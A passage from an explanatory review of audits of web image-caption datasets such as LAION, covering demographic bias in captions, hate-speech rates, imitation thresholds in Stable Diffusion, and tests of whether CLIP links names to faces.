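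| Group | Relative change beside crime words | Chance of a crime word, compared with the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 times |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 times |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 times |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 times |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 times |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 times |
| White | −22% | 0.78 times |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 times |

The last column is 1 + Δ. If a group's share is three times as large among captions with crime words as among all captions, then by Bayes' rule, pictures of that group are three times as likely as the average picture to have such a caption.

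The percentages make the gender gap look smaller than it is. A share that starts at 54.5% can grow by at most 83%, because it can't exceed 100%, while a small group's share can triple. Dividing one group's figure by another's avoids this problem. Pictures of people labelled Middle Eastern are about 3.9 times as likely to have a crime word in the caption as pictures of people labelled White, and for people labelled Black the ratio is 1.9. For men compared with women, the rough example gives a ratio of about five.

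A large relative change can also involve a small number of pictures. Even after their 22% drop, White people would still outnumber Black people about two to one beside crime words, because the dataset contains so many more White people.

### What the crime words refer to

These counts do not show that the captions call anyone a criminal. If a newspaper captions a photograph "Berit Halloway inspects the damage after arson attack", the count records the picture as a woman beside a crime word. It includes victims, police officers and lawyers in the same way. The list of crime words also contains "acquittal", which a caption might use for someone a court has just cleared.

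Some of the words on the list often have nothing to do with crime. Because so many web pages sell products, "battery" probably refers to phones and power tools more often than to violence. "Assassin" could come from the title of a video game. Girrbach and colleagues removed words they found too ambiguous, such as "insane", but kept these two.

The researchers also looked separately at the 59 crime words that occur at least 100 times in captions. All except "felony" leaned male, so a few odd words cannot explain the result for gender. That check did not cover race, so ambiguous words could have affected the race figures more.

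Another difficulty is that a caption applies to the whole image rather than to a particular person in it. About 17% of the images with people show both men and women, and the researchers were right to leave these out of the gender comparison, because the crime word might refer to a man or a woman. But excluding them does not help when everyone in the picture belongs to the same group. A photograph of a policeman arresting another man counts as male whether the word describes the policeman or the man he is arresting.

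The labels also record how people look to a classifier, which may differ from how they identify. Someone who is neither a man nor a woman is still labeled as one or the other, or as "unclear", a limitation that Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge. They would need other data to study how people who call themselves Black or Arab are treated on the web. Perceived identity is more suitable for studying what a model could learn, since the model has only the picture and the text to learn from.

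The same reasoning limits the objection about victims and officers. CLIP's training rewards it for matching a caption with its picture, regardless of who committed the crime. If "terrorist" often accompanies pictures of Middle Eastern men, CLIP could link the two even if every one of those men was a victim of terrorism. So the counts are good evidence of an association that models could learn, but they don't reliably show what the caption writers thought. Girrbach and colleagues found that such counts predict much of the gender bias in models trained on this kind of data.

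### How much comes from the pictures

Some of the association may come from the choice of photographs, and rewriting the captions would not remove that part. Girrbach and colleagues asked a larger version of InternVL3 to write a new description of every person in the dataset, using only objective details. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime word, but such words were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for people labelled Middle Eastern as for those labelled White.

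These gaps run in the same direction as those in the original captions but are smaller. The pictures themselves may contribute to the pattern. The researchers note that images of people who look Middle Eastern often show signs of armed conflict. But InternVL3's training data had its own biases, and the researchers found it hard to separate the model's effect from that of the pictures.

The researchers also searched the new descriptions for topics that were unusually common for each group. For Middle Eastern men, these included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men, they included basketball, American football and assault, and for White men, ice hockey, ageing and men's health. The method also produced some strange matches, such as linking Black women to volcanic eruptions, which the researchers could not explain.

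None of these comparisons uses the real world as a baseline. Men commit most violent crime, so an accurate archive of crime photographs would also show more men than women. The figure for Middle Eastern people depends on what happens in the region, which events photographers cover, which pictures websites publish and how they word the captions. Counting words cannot separate these causes, but it can establish that the group makes up a far larger share of the people shown beside crime words than of the people in the dataset overall.

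### Negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues ran the captions through VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1 based on its positive and negative words. After excluding captions that scored exactly zero, they found that 21% of captions for pictures of women were negative, compared with 33% for pictures of men. Among racial groups, Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%. The other groups differed less from one another.

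| Group | Negative share of non-neutral captions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 0.12 |
| Men | 33% | 0.06 |
| Middle Eastern | 40% | 0.03 |

White and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages among the racial groups, about 0.11. The negative shares leave out neutral captions, such as the product name "men's waterproof jacket", which have no emotional words to score. Including them would lower the shares. VADER has the same weakness as the list of crime words. It counts a caption about a family fleeing a war as negative, although the caption is not hostile to the family. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained sentiment classifier, so it does not depend on VADER's word list.

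The researchers found that captions beside pictures of women scored higher for hate speech than captions beside pictures of men, even though they also scored as more positive. This may be because many of the captions with high hate scores were sexual. Pornographic text can praise a woman's body in words that VADER counts as positive while still degrading her. The hate-speech program was also designed to detect hatred of women, so it may have missed some hostility towards men.

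### Hateful captions beside harmless pictures

An earlier audit, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), drew attention to pornography and malignant stereotypes in LAION-400M. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues asked whether a larger dataset would dilute such material. They used a program called pysentimiento to compare the captions of LAION-400M with those of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The program, which Girrbach and colleagues later used to detect hate speech, estimates the probability that a text is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive.

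Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold *P*:

$$\mathrm{HCR}(P)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i>P]$$

Here *N* is the number of captions, $p_i$ is the probability for caption *i*, and *P* is the threshold. The term in the sum is 1 if $p_i$ is above *P* and 0 otherwise. In the main comparison, *P* was 0.5, and a caption counted if any of its three probabilities exceeded that.

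| Dataset | Captions sampled | Hate Content Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 3.2 million | 0.298% | 0.292% to 0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 12.8 million | 0.344% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The rate is about 15% higher in the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues report a 12% increase because they cautiously compared the bottom of one interval with the top of the other. In a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, a rate of 0.344% amounts to about eight million captions.

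They suggest two possible reasons for the increase. LAION used a lower CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset, and it may also have drawn on worse parts of the web. They tested neither explanation. The comparison shows that growth did not dilute the hateful text, but it does not prove that growth itself makes a dataset more hateful, since the datasets differ in more than size.

Which captions count as hateful depends on the program that rates them. One caption in the sample was a political headline claiming that government spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed jobs. It scored 0.90 for hatefulness, though some readers would see it as ordinary party politics. Birhane and colleagues also note that nobody had tested how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African-American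 English as abusive. These problems make the figure of eight million uncertain, but they affect the comparison between the two datasets less, because the same program rated both.

LAION's safety score comes from a classifier that processes only the image. Birhane and colleagues checked how well this score identifies hateful captions in LAION-2B-en. They found that 6.25% of the images flagged as unsafe had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the images rated safe. Removing the flagged images therefore lowers the rate of hateful captions but leaves those paired with images rated safe. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women, although the photograph itself was inoffensive.

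These numbers also allow an estimate of how much hateful text remains. If *f* is the share of images that the classifier flagged, the two rates should average out to the overall rate:

$$0.24\,(1-f)+6.25\,f=0.344$$

This gives an *f* of about 1.7%. The safe-looking images would then account for more than two-thirds of the hateful captions (0.24 × 0.983 / 0.344), because there are so many of these images, even though few of their captions are hateful.

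Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering the text as well as the images. The CLIP filter can't replace text filtering, because an insulting caption can still match its picture well. Hong and colleagues cite hypothetical examples in which a racist or misogynist caption passes the filter while a reasonable description of the same picture fails.

### Words for queer identities

A classifier cannot determine sexual orientation from a photograph, so an audit of how a dataset represents queer people has to start with the accompanying text. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-400M for terms such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender". They used one classifier to sort the text into topics and another to detect sexual content in the images.

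| Term | Most common topics |
|---|---|
| Lesbian | Adult videos, LGBT pornography, pornography |
| Gay | LGBT, LGBT pornography, online images |
| Bisexual | LGBT, pornography, online images |
| Transgender | LGBT, social issues, discrimination |
| Queer | LGBT, event listings, online images |
| Heterosexuality | Pornography and adult videos |

The last row suggests that queer identities are not the only ones the web sexualises. A likely explanation is that people seldom mention heterosexuality unless sex is the subject. A wedding photograph of a man and a woman, for example, gets a caption like "bride and groom", without the word "heterosexual".

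Something similar can happen with "lesbian". If a couple posts a holiday picture with the alt text "Anna and Mia in Lisbon", the audit does not count it, and a model learns nothing about the word from it. The audit therefore describes how captions use these terms, but provides little evidence of how often the web shows queer people in everyday situations. But how captions use the term is what matters when someone types "lesbian couple" into an image generator.

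The image results are less certain than the topics, which came from the text and did not depend on an image classifier. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants discussed a hypothetical system for removing sexually explicit images and argued that such classifiers flag queer bodies regardless of context. The workshop did not measure this bias, but if the classifier that Díaz and colleagues used had it, their results would overstate how often queer terms accompany sexual images.

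Díaz and colleagues call their analysis a toy demonstration of a method for auditing data, and they do not describe the classifiers in detail. The evidence is enough to show that pornography dominates the captions that use "lesbian", but measuring exact rates would require a more thorough study.

They also considered what a developer could do about it. Filtering out sexual content might remove nearly half the examples of some identity terms, leaving a model much less to learn their meaning from. They suggest adding other examples to restore the balance. Another option is to keep the sexual material but tag it, so that a model can learn to recognise it without producing it unprompted.

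## Caption counts and which people and styles a model can reproduce

When more captions include a name, a model has more chances to connect that name with a face or a style. Researchers have tested this by counting names and other words in the open datasets and comparing the counts with what the trained models can do. For image generators from before about 2024, the counts predict much of which people and styles a model can reproduce.

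### Performance and frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 ordinary concepts, such as goldfish, hats and abbeys, appeared in five training datasets, including LAION-400M. They took the concepts from 27 test datasets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the image.

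They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. If *n* is the number of matching pairs, performance on a concept roughly followed

$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

so that every tenfold increase in *n* added the same amount, *b*. Suppose accuracy rises by ten points between 100 and 1,000 images. The next ten points then take another 9,000 images, and the ten after that another 90,000.

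Models might also do well on common concepts because a large dataset contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images that most resembled the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million image-caption pairs. CLIP models trained on the rest performed much worse overall, but frequency still predicted which concepts they handled well.

The evidence for image generators is weaker. The main comparison uses a program that rates how attractive a picture is, and an attractive picture can leave out the requested subject, though Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends with CLIP scores and human ratings. Their averages also cannot show how many pictures of one person a generator needs to reproduce that person.

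### How to measure an imitation threshold

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training images of a person or art style from which a model can draw that person or style recognisably. The picture can be new and does not have to copy a training photograph. Their study is the final version of their paper on Van Gogh, which first appeared in October 2024 with somewhat different results.

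Researchers could directly measure how many pictures a generator needs to reproduce a person by training generators on datasets that differ only in how many pictures of that person they contain. Even if each test halved the remaining range, someone with 100,000 pictures would require about 17 models. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost $10 million for one person.

They instead compared different people within the same trained model. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists, whose names ranged from hardly occurring in LAION to occurring hundreds of thousands of times. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, and the latent diffusion model that Rombach and colleagues trained on LAION-400M.

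To count the images of each person, the researchers first searched the captions for the person's name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. They also collected up to ten reference photographs of the person from Google Images. They had to check these by hand because the faces their program picked out for Miguel Bezos all belonged to his son Jeff.

A face-recognition model turned every face into a vector. If a face in a LAION image had a cosine similarity above 0.46 with any reference photograph of a person, the image counted as a picture of that person. Among the reference photographs, the average similarity was at least 0.56 for every person and at most 0.36 for every pair of different people, so the researchers set the cut-off halfway between these values.

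For artists, they used CLIP to discard images that were not art, then a second model to discard art in somebody else's style. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained that second model for *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, using half a million LAION images labeled with the artists, media and movements named in their captions. It was correct about 95% of the time but could not distinguish the work of the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi.

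Based on this filtering, only an estimated 60% of the images show the person or style named in the caption, so searching the captions alone would have overstated most counts.

The researchers next had each model generate 1,000 images of every person and style, using 200 random starting points for each of five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of X". The imitation score is the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs that resemble them most. They used only ten because a model may learn only one version of a person's appearance. Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs show him at various ages, with various beards and hairstyles, but Stable Diffusion generated images of him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard.

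Finally, they lined people up from the fewest training images to the most and looked for the place where the scores jump. They used a change-detection algorithm called PELT. With a single jump, the task amounts to finding the position *k* that makes this sum smallest:

$$\sum_{i\le k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{i>k}(s_i-\bar s_{\text{after}})^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of person *i*, and the two barred terms are the average scores before and after the split. An invented example with eight people shows how it works:

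| Training images | 20 | 60 | 150 | 310 | 420 | 900 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation score | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If all eight people form one group, the squared differences from the average add up to 0.114. Splitting them into two groups after the fourth person reduces the sum to 0.004, so the threshold lies between 310 and 420 images. PELT can find several jumps, and Verma and colleagues took the first as the threshold.

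### The estimates and how firm they are

In Stable Diffusion 1.1, people with few training images scored close to zero, and the most famous reached about 0.5. Berit Halloway, with three copies of one headshot, would score close to zero. In the table, the number before the slash is from the 2024 version of the paper, and the number after it is from the 2025 version.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
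|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 / 399 | 234 / 284 | 112 / 304 | 198 / 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 / 371 | 234 / 302 | 112 / 302 | 198 / 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 / 617 | 369 / 385 | 185 / 330 | 241 / 292 |
| Latent diffusion model | – / 626 | – / 449 | – / 416 | – / 412 |

Every estimate rose between the first and final versions, and the one for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 nearly tripled, although the model had not changed. Two changes in method may explain the increases. The final version compares generated pictures with the ten closest of a person's training images instead of all of them. It also repeats the calculation on 1,000 random selections of people and reports the average.

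The paper gives two error margins for these averages. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, it reports 399 ± 3 in one passage and 399 ± 85 in another. Both margins can be correct if 85 is the spread of the 1,000 results and 3 is that spread divided by the square root of 1,000. In that case, the ±3 describes only how precisely the researchers know the average, and running the calculation more times would shrink it. The ±85 is more informative, since it means another selection of celebrities could easily have given 320 or 480.

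People's judgements mostly agreed with the thresholds. Fifteen participants rated 100 generated images of 40 celebrities by how much they looked like the real person. Half of the celebrities had fewer training images than the threshold and half had more. The ratings agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%). An art expert did the same for 20 styles and agreed with the threshold on 19 (95%).

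This supports the general pattern more than the exact numbers, because only about a fifth of the 400 celebrities have between 200 and 800 training images. The others have so few or so many that a threshold of 250 or 700 would classify them just as well. If the 40 in the human test were a typical selection, about eight of them could help locate the threshold.

The counts are probably too low, because about a quarter of the images were no longer online when the researchers tried to download them. Most of those links may still have worked when the models were trained. If the missing images were like the others, a threshold of 399 corresponds to about 540 images at training time. If 60% of the images captioned with a person's name show that person, 540 images correspond to about 900 captions. A threshold closer to 900 is therefore more suitable for someone who can search LAION's captions but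 cannot check the faces.

### A gradual rise

Verma and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they controlled the counts. They found ten politicians who had become well known only after LAION's captions were collected, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 (trained it further) on photographs of them. Each training set had 10,000 images, with 50 to 800 showing the politician and the rest chosen at random from LAION.

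| Photographs of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The researchers counted a score of 0.26 as imitation because that was the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. The fine-tuned models reached that score at 250 photographs. The researchers had estimated 234 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without fine-tuning, and they conclude that their method is accurate.

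The two numbers may be close partly by luck. The experiment's 250 photographs made up one fortieth of its training set, while the 234 images make up about one ten-millionth of LAION's English pairs. It would be surprising if a model needed the same number in both situations.

The scores also rise without any clear jump at 250. Each doubling of the number of photographs adds between 0.05 and 0.09, which is close to the logarithmic pattern that Udandarao and colleagues found for ordinary concepts. A change-detection algorithm will also split a gradual rise if it is large enough, so a change point does not prove there was a step. The average over ten politicians could hide sharper jumps at a different count for each of them. A few hundred images is better understood as the range where a model typically starts to reproduce a named person than as a threshold that applies to everyone.

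Verma and colleagues suggest using the threshold as evidence in copyright and privacy disputes, reasoning that a model cannot reproduce somebody who appears less often than that. But a politician with 200 photographs in the experiment already scored 0.21, and a friend might well recognise a face that the definition counts as a failure.

The threshold also applies only to a generator as its developer released it. The first version of the paper mentions DreamBooth, which teaches a trained generator a new subject from very few pictures. A stranger who wanted fake photographs of Halloway could use DreamBooth with several real ones from her firm's website, even if her name were not in LAION.

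### Spelling and crowded photographs

Some people's scores are far from what their image counts would predict. Thandiwe Newton scored 0.26 with Stable Diffusion 1.1, although her count of 172 images suggested the model would be almost unable to draw her. Celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04.

The older spelling, "Thandie", explains this, because it brings her total to 12,349 images, far above any of the thresholds. The two spellings have such similar vectors that a prompt with the rarer one also uses what the model learned from the common one.

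Verma and colleagues found that most of the celebrities who scored well despite a low count had a second name of this kind. The same was true of artists such as the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, who has 19 images under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa". A low count for one version of a name is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot draw somebody. Similarly, a developer who deleted every caption with "Thandiwe" would leave nearly all of Newton's pictures in the training data.

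Cacee Cobb, by contrast, has a count well above the threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, but the model drew her badly, perhaps because nearly all her pictures are group photographs. If someone nearly always appears beside the same companion and the captions name both, nothing in the data shows which name belongs to which face.

Counting only the pictures in which a person is alone would put several such cases where they belong:

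| Person | All images | Alone in the picture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacee Cobb | 706 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Sofia Hellqvist | 1,296 | 67 | 5% |
| Charli D'Amelio | 472 | 82 | 17% |

Photographs that show several people could also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities in every model. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did.

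But group photographs account for only about 20% of the celebrities who scored poorly despite a high count. The researchers found no common cause for the rest. They say that image resolution, the variety of the pictures and how well each caption matches its picture could also matter, and a simple count doesn't measure these.

### Why the main estimate is not an experiment

The estimates in the table compare Cobb with people who have more or fewer pictures in LAION, without changing how often any celebrity appears there. These people also differ in many other ways, so Verma and colleagues make three assumptions in order to use the comparison to estimate what would happen if one person had more pictures. They tested each assumption and concluded that all three hold.

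The researchers assume that people within a group are interchangeable, so that the model would draw any two people with 300 images equally well. To test this, they compared people whose counts differed by fewer than ten images. The average difference in score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians, but positive and negative differences cancel out in these averages. If one person scores 0.25 more than someone with a similar count, and another scores 0.25 less, the average is zero, though neither pair is interchangeable. The spread of the differences is a better test, and Newton and Cobb show that some of them are large.

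Another assumption is that nothing else affects both the count and the score, though fame could. A film star has many pictures in LAION, many of them sharp, well-lit professional portraits. Her name was probably also common in the undisclosed data used to train OpenAI's CLIP, which supplies the text encoder for the first series of Stable Diffusion. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts common in one web dataset tend to be common in others, even those collected differently. Part of what looks like the effect of LAION's captions could therefore come from the encoder.

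Some evidence suggests that the text encoder matters. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 share a text encoder and have nearly the same threshold for politicians, while version 2.1 has a different encoder and a higher threshold. The latent diffusion model, whose text encoder was not pretrained on OpenAI's data, needed the most images. Verma and colleagues suggest that its smaller training set may be the reason, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

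The fine-tuning experiment avoids most of this problem because the researchers set the counts themselves and the politicians became known too late to appear in the original training data. It is good evidence that adding photographs of a person makes a model better at drawing them, but ordinary training may require a different number.

They also assume that every image of a person teaches the model equally much. To test this, they fine-tuned the model 20 times for each of five people, using a different random set of 400 photographs each time. The scores barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. But random sets of 400 contain good and bad photographs in similar proportions, so the test shows that large samples are interchangeable, not that individual images are. Verma and colleagues themselves wrote in the paper's first version that people with mostly close-up portraits scored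 higher than people in cluttered photographs.

The counting method also makes the simplifying assumption that a person appears only in images whose captions name them. The researchers searched 100,000 random LAION images for the ten most famous celebrities on their list. They found 120 faces, but only six of the captions included the person's name. Abraham Lincoln accounted for 52 of those faces, and only one caption named him.

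They consider this a small error because the 51 missed pictures are only 0.051% of the images they searched. But those 51 are 98% of the pictures of Lincoln. The check itself may also be faulty. The main count implies that about 16 of the 100,000 images should have shown Donald Trump with his name in the caption, but the check found 16 pictures of him and no captions with his name.

If many pictures of a person lack the name in their captions, the threshold still makes sense as a count of pictures captioned with the name, but not as the total number of photographs of that person in the data. A photograph of Lincoln captioned "old portrait of a president" does little to teach a model what "Abraham Lincoln" looks like.

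### How strongly artists' names change pictures

Other studies tested artists' names directly, without counting training images. Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a painting in the style of each of 96 artists. It imitated Georges Seurat well, but its pictures for Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, looked little like his work. The earlier version 1.4 could imitate him. The researchers cite reports that the developer had removed his work from the training data, though version 2.1's new text encoder might also have weakened the link between his name and his style.

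A model cannot necessarily imitate an artist who has produced a lot of art. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri et al., 2025) examined 372 prolific artists and three popular generators. With simple prompts, the styles of 20% of the artists appeared to be at risk of copying.

Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, measured how much an artist's name in a prompt changes the generated picture. For each of 110 artists whose names are common in prompts, they generated one picture with the name and one without it, from the same random starting point. They then compared the two pictures using CLIP, where a lower similarity means that the name changed the picture more.

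| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 |

Artists' names had the largest effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the smallest in PixArt-Σ, another open generator. In all three models, a name changed the picture less when the prompt was detailed, since other words also described the style. Each additional name also had a smaller effect. In SDXL with simple prompts, the similarity was 0.571 between pictures made with no artist's name and with one, 0.711 between one and two names, and 0.782 between two and three.

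Part of the change doesn't depend on which artist is named, since almost any painter's name might turn a photograph of the sea into a painting. To test whether the names also produce distinct styles, Su and colleagues trained programs to identify from a picture which of 100 artists the prompt had named. The best programs were right nearly 91% of the time on the easiest pictures, compared with 1% for random guessing, so many names have their own recognisable effect.

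The table does not include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, two generators that were recent at the time. When Su and colleagues tried them, an artist's name often had little or no effect, even in a simple prompt, and most of the pictures looked like photographs with or without it. They left both models out of the main comparison for this reason, though they had only looked at examples and had not measured the effect.

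Su and colleagues suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data. Or the artists' pictures may have stayed in while their names disappeared from the captions, for instance because a model rewrote the captions. They think these generators may still be able to imitate a style if the user describes it in other words. A count of LAION captions cannot predict how a model responds to a name if its developer trained it on different text.

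## Testing whether trained models link names to faces

Researchers test trained models as well as counting captions, because the counts cannot show whether a model learned to link a particular person's name and face. An auditor can give CLIP a photograph and several names, then see which name scores highest. If the right name scores highest far more often than expected by chance, the training data probably paired that name with that face.

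### Identity inference

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test called identity inference. They propose that people use it to find out whether a company trained a model on their pictures. Whoever runs the test needs several photographs of the person and lists the true name among false ones.

The researchers used up to 30 photographs of each person and 1,000 candidate names. They placed every name in 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X". For each template, the model picks the best-matching name for each photograph, and the name it picks most often becomes the template's answer. An invented example with five photographs of Berit Halloway and two templates looks like this:

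| Template | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of X" | Halloway | Moss | Halloway | Halloway | Pruitt | Halloway |
| "X on a photo" | Moss | Moss | Halloway | Moss | Pruitt | Moss |

The score *S* is the number of templates with the right answer:

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{21}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_n=\text{true name}]$$

Hintersdorf and colleagues count a person as part of the training data if *S* is at least 1, so Halloway would be counted because of the first template.

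A model that had never seen Halloway could also pass by luck. The researchers put the odds at (1/1000)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of photographs that get the right name. That is tiny for almost any *k*, but it treats the photographs as independent guesses. Pictures of one woman look alike, so a model might give them all the same name for no good reason. If each of the 1,000 names is equally likely to be a template's answer, the chance of at least one right answer in 21 templates is 1 − 0.999<sup>21</sup>, or about 2.1%. That is still low, and close to the error rate the researchers observed.

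### People who appeared 75 times

To be certain who was in the training data, the researchers trained their own CLIP models on Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 2.8 million image-text pairs. The dataset's creators had already replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". The researchers chose 200 celebrities who seemed to appear in the dataset rarely or never, then added captioned photographs of 100 of them and left out the other 100.

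The test detected more than 95% of the included people when each had 75 pairs, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the people left out. With ten pairs each, it detected about two-thirds of the included people. With one pair each, it detected 24.9% in one type of model, about twelve times the rate expected by chance.

Several features of the experiment made detection easier. The models went through the data 50 times, so even a person with one pair appeared 50 times. The captions also contained very few names besides the added ones, while the decoys were random combinations of common American first names and surnames. An included person's name may therefore have been the only candidate that appeared with a face in the training data, and it could have scored well for that reason alone. Such a score would still show that the name was in the training data, but it would be weaker evidence that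 the model had linked the name to one particular face.

The same test also worked on models that other developers had trained on LAION-400M, whose captions contain many names. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested 144 celebrities whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions and detected at least 69% of them with each of three models. The largest model did best, identifying about three in five of the people who had only 25 to 50 image-caption pairs among the 400 million.

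There were no false alarms, but only eight of the celebrities tested were absent from LAION-400M. All 507 actors from the researchers' main source of photographs were in the dataset, so the researchers had to look for absent people among less internationally known Europeans. With only eight people, a test would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty even if the true false-alarm rate were 31%. The 100 people left out of the smaller dataset provide much better evidence that false alarms are rare.

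### One name among a million

Identity inference begins with a name the auditor already knows. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) instead asked how many people a model can name from photographs alone, a task they call identity extraction. They used pictures of about 8,000 people from the face dataset VGGFace2. The candidate names were those of all these people, plus about a million names of living people from the English Wikipedia.

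This test is harder, and it also removes the problem with unfamiliar decoys. Most of the 8,000 people have names that occur in LAION's captions, so the model has to choose among many names from its training data.

The audit gives an answer only when one name is clearly ahead of the runner-up. A stricter rule produces fewer answers, but a larger share of them are right. Webster and Furon therefore report the share of people named at a fixed precision. At 99.5% precision, one answer in 200 is wrong.

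| Model | Training data | Named at 95% precision | Named at 99.5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14 | LAION-2B-en | 47% | 33% |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B-en | 42% | 23% |
| ConvNeXt-XXLarge | LAION-2B-en | 42% | 16% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B-en | 39% | 0.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | DataComp, faces blurred | 30% | 16% |
| ViT-L-14 | DataComp, faces blurred | 25% | 1.9% |

The most susceptible model, ViT-G-14, correctly named about a third of the people, nearly 3,000 by the researchers' count, with perhaps 15 mistakes. The figure of 0.7% for one of the ViT-H-14 models probably understates how many people it can name. It amounts to only 50 or 60 people, and in a group that small a single wrong answer brings precision below 99.5%, so the model must have made a mistake among its most confident answers. At 95% precision, it named nearly as many people as the others.

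These results used every available photograph of each person, several hundred on average. With ten photographs per person, ViT-G-14 named 19% of the people at 99.5% precision.

### Names that fit the face

A model can pick the right name for a person who wasn't in its training data. An auditor might show it a photograph of such a person, a Korean man named Park Min-jun, and offer his name along with 999 others like Mary Smith and James Wilson. The model may choose the Korean name because the man looks Korean. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the man was in the training data.

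Hintersdorf and colleagues anticipated this and recommended decoys culturally similar to the true name, though their own decoys were all common American names. This mattered less for them because nearly all their celebrities were white Americans. Webster and Furon counted only 46 non-white people in the dataset that supplied most of the celebrities, compared with several thousand in VGGFace2.

The researchers repeated the earlier test on this more varied group, then added more decoy names. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one to wrongly flag 0.25% of the people who were not in the training data. The original version detected 16.7% of the people that ViT-G-14 had trained on, and the version with the full set of Wikipedia names detected 34.6%. The researchers think the larger set contains enough names of every kind that apparent ethnicity or sex is no longer enough to identify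 the right name.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the comparison group had about 1,000 people, so a false-alarm rate of 0.25% means two or three of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the improvement was much smaller, from 55.4% to 60.8%. Some false alarms may have been correct, since Webster and Furon counted someone as part of the training data only if their name appeared more than ten times in LAION's captions.

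Naming a face is much harder when the model must also decide whether the right name is on the list. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) found that CLIP chose the right name from a list of 500 celebrities for 88.7% of photographs. When they removed half of the test subjects from the list and allowed CLIP to name only 1% of the photographs of those people, it correctly named 55.5% of the photographs of people still on the list.

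### Why most of the test subjects are celebrities

Researchers test celebrities because the tests require many photographs of each person and because testing private individuals could violate their privacy. Hintersdorf and colleagues give both reasons. But most people whose names appear in web captions are not famous, so success rates for celebrities are weak evidence of how well models link those people's names to their faces.

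Models also differ in how many celebrities they can name. Rubab and colleagues found that MetaCLIP, which has the same design as CLIP but different training data, correctly named the person in 70.1% of photographs of the 500 celebrities on the list, while Google's SigLIP did so in 47.0%.

They also tested CLIP on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection that includes many less famous people. They used the number of photographs of each person in the collection as a rough measure of that person's presence on the web.

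| Photographs of the person in the collection | Share that CLIP named correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% |

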